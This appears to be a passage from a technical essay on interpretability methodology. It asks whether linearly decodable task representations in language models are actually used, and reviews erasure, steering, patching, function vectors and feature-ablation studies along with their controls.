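Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 alone. Many computers add and subtract with a single circuit that takes two numbers and a control bit. The circuit uses the bit, but it has no separate procedures for adding and subtracting. A model might likewise use a task direction as one more input to components that work on every task.

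### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists also train linear classifiers on recorded activity, and they have debated the same inference for longer. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if a classifier can extract information from patterns of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. They use "represent" to mean that the brain state carries the information and that the brain uses it.

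They reconstruct the case for the dictum as follows. If a group of neurons encodes something, other neurons must be able to decode it. A receiving neuron can compute roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if the classifier succeeds, the information is in a form the brain could use.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the dictum because a linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, most neurons in brain area MT respond to the direction of visual motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. Yet when classifiers in one study decoded direction from brain scans, they were right 86% of the time in the primary visual cortex and 65% in MT. Failure to decode is also poor evidence that the information is absent. In monkeys, classifiers could not identify faces from scans of an area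 where recordings from single neurons show a strong response to identity.

A classifier can also succeed when the brain uses a different code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Similarly, a probe for "needs a calculation" could succeed on a model that represents only digits and question words, if the label follows from them.

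The best reply is that linear readability still matters because the next stage of processing can use such information in a single step. This reply is stronger for language models than for brains. One point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, and no neuron receives that average as input. In a language model, the residual stream vector that a researcher records is the same one the next layer receives, and apart from rescaling, that layer begins by taking weighted sums of it. A layer could therefore read any direction a probe finds. But the probe's weights are fitted to the label, while the layer's weights were fixed by training and may not read that direction. So the reply supports only the claim that the model could use the information.

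Ritchie and colleagues propose linking the geometry of brain activity to behaviour. In some studies, people responded faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary. For task types, a researcher could check whether models choose the wrong tool more often for prompts near the boundary. But ambiguous wording could both place a prompt near the boundary and lead the model to choose the wrong tool, so the correlation would not establish step 4. With a language model, a researcher can change the vector directly.

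### Erasing the difference

If later layers use a difference, removing it should change the output. The simplest way to remove a probe's direction $w$ is to project it out:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Every prompt then has $w \cdot x' = 0$, so this probe gives them all the same score. A new probe may still separate the classes. In the earlier example, the two dimensions are correlated and the class means differ only in the first. Projecting out the best probe's direction there still lets a new probe reach 68% accuracy, while projecting out the difference between the class means reduces its accuracy to chance.

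In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's last layer, projected out the classifier's directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

Linear probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Erasing this information did not hurt word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

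The result for phrases applies only to the last layer, which is followed only by the word-prediction step. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers, prediction did get worse. A property can therefore still be readable in a layer after the model has finished using it.

Repeated projection also removes much more than the label. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran part of the study and compared repeated projection with mean projection, which removes one direction per class, based on the class means. The table shows word prediction accuracy in percent, which was 94.1 before any erasure.

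| Property erased | Repeated projection | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than the repeated projections. In one case, there were 779 of these projections in a space of 768 dimensions. With mean projection, erasing the property always did more damage than the random control, but far less than erasing it with repeated projections. Much of the damage from repeated projections therefore probably came from losing other information.

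Removing only a few random directions is a weak control, because a random direction usually accounts for much less of the vectors' variation than a difference between class means does. A stronger control for task types would erase the difference between two topics or two formats.

Erasure can also overstate or understate how much the model uses the task type. If most arithmetic prompts are multiple-choice, erasing the task difference also removes much of the format difference, and the model may depend on the format instead. Erasure may also have no effect on a model that does use the task type, because later layers restore the information from other tokens or from a nonlinear form. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags at any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. A researcher who erases the task type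 at the last token should therefore also try erasing it at every token and every later layer.

### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a vector instead of removing one. The researcher replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks whether the output shifts towards the other task.

Any large enough push can change the output, so the usual control is a random direction of the same length. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from events labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points. The effects of the probe's direction were 23.7 points above and 17.8 points below that of the random one. The study used only one random direction, which it describes as a limited control. Random directions vary in their effects, so a researcher needs to test many of them, and to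 use more prompts than the 15 or fewer that Sahoo and colleagues used.

A probe's weight vector is often a poor choice for steering. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-70B use a tool less by steering with directions that separate headings for code from headings for written reasoning. All the directions had the same length. The probe's direction separated the headings perfectly, but average tool use was 1.24 with it, compared with 1.68 with a random direction and 0.24 with the difference between class means.

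The two-dimensional example shows why this can happen. Adding the probe's weight vector also shifts the second dimension, where the classes have the same mean, so the activations move away from both classes instead of moving from one class to the other.

A failed steering attempt is weak evidence that the model does not use a distinction. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could detect how expert the audience was, but that steering along the probe's direction did not produce the expected change. The paper concludes that the model encodes this state without using it, but another direction, layer or strength might have worked.

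Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that produced the same behaviour. The model is unlikely to rely on all of them in ordinary use. A vector taken from translation prompts might also make French words more likely without making the model translate.

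The most avoidable mistake is to score steering with the probe that supplied the direction. If $v = w$, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \alpha w) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Adding a vector along a linear probe's direction raises the probe's score by a fixed amount, whatever the model does. The residual stream also carries the added vector forward, so the same probe can give a higher score several layers later even if no layer has responded to the change. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) controls for this by adding a random vector of matching size and measuring how much of it is still readable at later layers.

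*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses separate validation probes to score its interventions on measures defined in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). Completeness is how fully the intervention changes the intended property, selectivity is how little it changes another property, and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45. An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so its reliability is low. Separate probes reduce the circularity but do not remove it, because probes trained on similar prompts tend to find similar directions. They also measure only whether the vectors changed as intended, so evidence that the model uses a property has to come from the model's output.

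### Patching, task vectors and function vectors

In patching, the researcher saves an activation vector from one run and uses it to replace one in a second run. The researcher usually measures the effect as the change in the probability of the answer that the first prompt's task would require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, while erasure tests whether the output suffers without it.

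The patched vector contains everything the model has computed at that position, possibly including the answer. Using a different question in the second run helps, because the model then has to apply the task to new material.

Two studies in 2023 used interventions of this kind to find compact representations of tasks. Both gave models a few worked examples, such as pairs of opposites, and then a new word. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) argue in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the model compresses the examples into a single task vector, and that later computation needs only this vector and the new word.

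Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible. Each attention step has several heads that work separately.

1. They averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples of one task.
2. They ran the model on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much more probable the right answer became.
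4. They took the heads with the largest average effect over many tasks (10 in the model GPT-J) and added up their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

They then added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

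| Model | Prompt | Without function vector | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in other prompt formats. Across 20 other templates without examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 40% with the vector and 6% without it, though accuracy with the vector varied widely. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence ending in "it usually means", the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced an opposite from 0.3% to 68%.

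This is good evidence for step 4, because a vector from one set of prompts makes the model perform the task on new words. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also supports the reverse test, noting that learning from examples collapses when researchers erase the outputs of these heads. However, the effect of adding the function vector depends strongly on depth, and Todd and colleagues found that it did little in late layers. A probe should still detect the added vector easily there, so the same vector can be easy to read but have little influence.

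### The heads that separate tasks and the heads that drive them

A function vector depends on the prompt's format as well as the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven tasks, such as antonyms and translation, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the function vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple choice for the same task.

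The researchers then ranked attention heads in two ways. One ranking used patching, as Todd and colleagues had done. The other measured whether a head gave similar outputs for prompts with the same task, regardless of format. In every model, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top 20. The heads that best group prompts by task are therefore mostly not the ones that affect the answer most.

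The heads that group prompts by task still have some influence on the model's output. The researchers summed these heads' outputs to make "concept vectors" and added them to the model's activations on prompts that mixed antonym examples with translation examples. Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate "salty" into French. Function vectors for antonyms made "sweet" much more likely if they came from open-ended English questions. Those from French prompts made French words more likely, and those from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format they came from. In general, though, their effects were smaller than those of function vectors from the matching format.

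High probe accuracy across formats can therefore reflect a representation that has some effect on the model's answer but is not its main cause. Opiełka and colleagues did not train linear probes, so it is unknown how closely a probe's direction would match their concept vectors.

### Instructions before and after tuning

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole argument on task types. It studies OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at three stages of training: the base model, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and a version trained further on preferences between answers.

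Four of the eight tasks formed two pairs that share the same questions, so that only the instruction determines the answer. In one pair, the model was given an adjective and had to state either its comparative or its antonym. In the other, it was given an animal and had to state either its colour or whether it can fly. The other four tasks came from an existing benchmark and involved metaphors, implied answers, counting objects and sarcasm.

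To test separability, the researchers had a language model rephrase each instruction in 200 ways and recorded the vector at the instruction's last token. A linear probe identified the task with more than 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models. In a two-dimensional projection, the tasks formed clusters that were not linearly separable. This accuracy does not establish steps 2 and 3, because rephrasings of "state its antonym" share words that a text baseline could also use to identify the task.

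The patching experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers ran the model on an instruction followed by a question, then ran it again with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction. They copied the vector from the instruction's last token to the filler's position, at either one layer or two at once. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Because both tasks in a pair use the same questions, the copied vector must have supplied information about the task.

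Patching two layers together often helped more than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers call this superadditivity and conclude that linearly separable representations can still interact nonlinearly. One reason may be that layers at different depths use the instruction. A patch at layer 7 can't affect earlier layers, and a vector patched in at layer 3 may drift from its original value by layer 7.

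Part of the superadditivity may come from the main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank. If the answer is 20th without a patch, 5th with either patch and 1st with both, the reciprocals are 0.05, 0.2 and 1. Each patch alone raises the reciprocal by 0.15, while both together raise it by 0.95, even if their effects on the answer's raw score add up. The researchers also report the pattern for raw scores, which avoids this problem.

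The paper's significance tests add no further evidence. They use the share of 100 examples in which the combined effect was at least the sum of the separate effects. The reported t-statistics, around −1,000, match a comparison of this share, which lies between 0 and 1, with 50. Such a test is significant whatever the data. Working backwards from the reported statistic for layers 3 and 7 on the flying task, one of the paper's main examples, gives a share of 39% in the smaller instruction-tuned model. The average combined effect may therefore exceed the sum because of large gains on a minority of examples.

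To study how later layers use the instruction, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths through the 1-billion-parameter models. They replaced each nonlinear step with a linear one that is exact for the given input, which turns the model's output into a sum over paths from input tokens. They followed only the tokens each head attended to most and kept the paths that ranked the right answer in the top 100. For different tasks, paths from the end of the instruction ran through similar heads in the early layers and different heads in later ones. They conclude that the instruction's vector selects the pathway that solves the task. They argue that base models form the same vectors, but that only instruction tuning gives those vectors this role.

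If they are right, the base and tuned models separate the tasks equally well, but only the tuned ones use the separation to select a pathway. Separability alone would then not show that a model uses the separation. The patching results support a weaker version of this claim, because in the 7-billion-parameter models the copied vectors improved the tuned versions' answers more than the base version's.

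The evidence for pathway selection itself is weaker. Tracing paths involves no intervention, so it cannot show that the heads are necessary. The reported overlap figures compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task, not two tasks. The overlap is 0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers but only 0.18 to 0.48 in the later groups of layers, so which later heads the method identifies depends heavily on the setting. Some of the apparent differences between tasks may therefore come from the method.

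### Splitting a probe's direction into features

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, only part of that direction may be responsible for the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with a probe for truth instead of task type. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe's direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

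They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few active features out of 16,384. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, the probe's score (leaving out the offset) is approximately

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i).$$

The researchers ranked the features by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, although about two would be expected by chance. They then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream.

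| How they chose the 16 features | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including strength | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Effect of a small change on the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. A researcher who judged the two interventions by the probe's score would therefore wrongly conclude that the first had more effect on the model's answers.

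The title overstates the results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does have a causal effect. The most effective features in the table were also chosen using the probe, but with each feature's activity taken into account. Choosing features by the probe's weights alone failed because it can pick out features that are rarely active. The random control is weak for the same reason, since most of the 16,384 features are inactive on any given prompt and removing them changes almost nothing. The gap was also narrower when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe.
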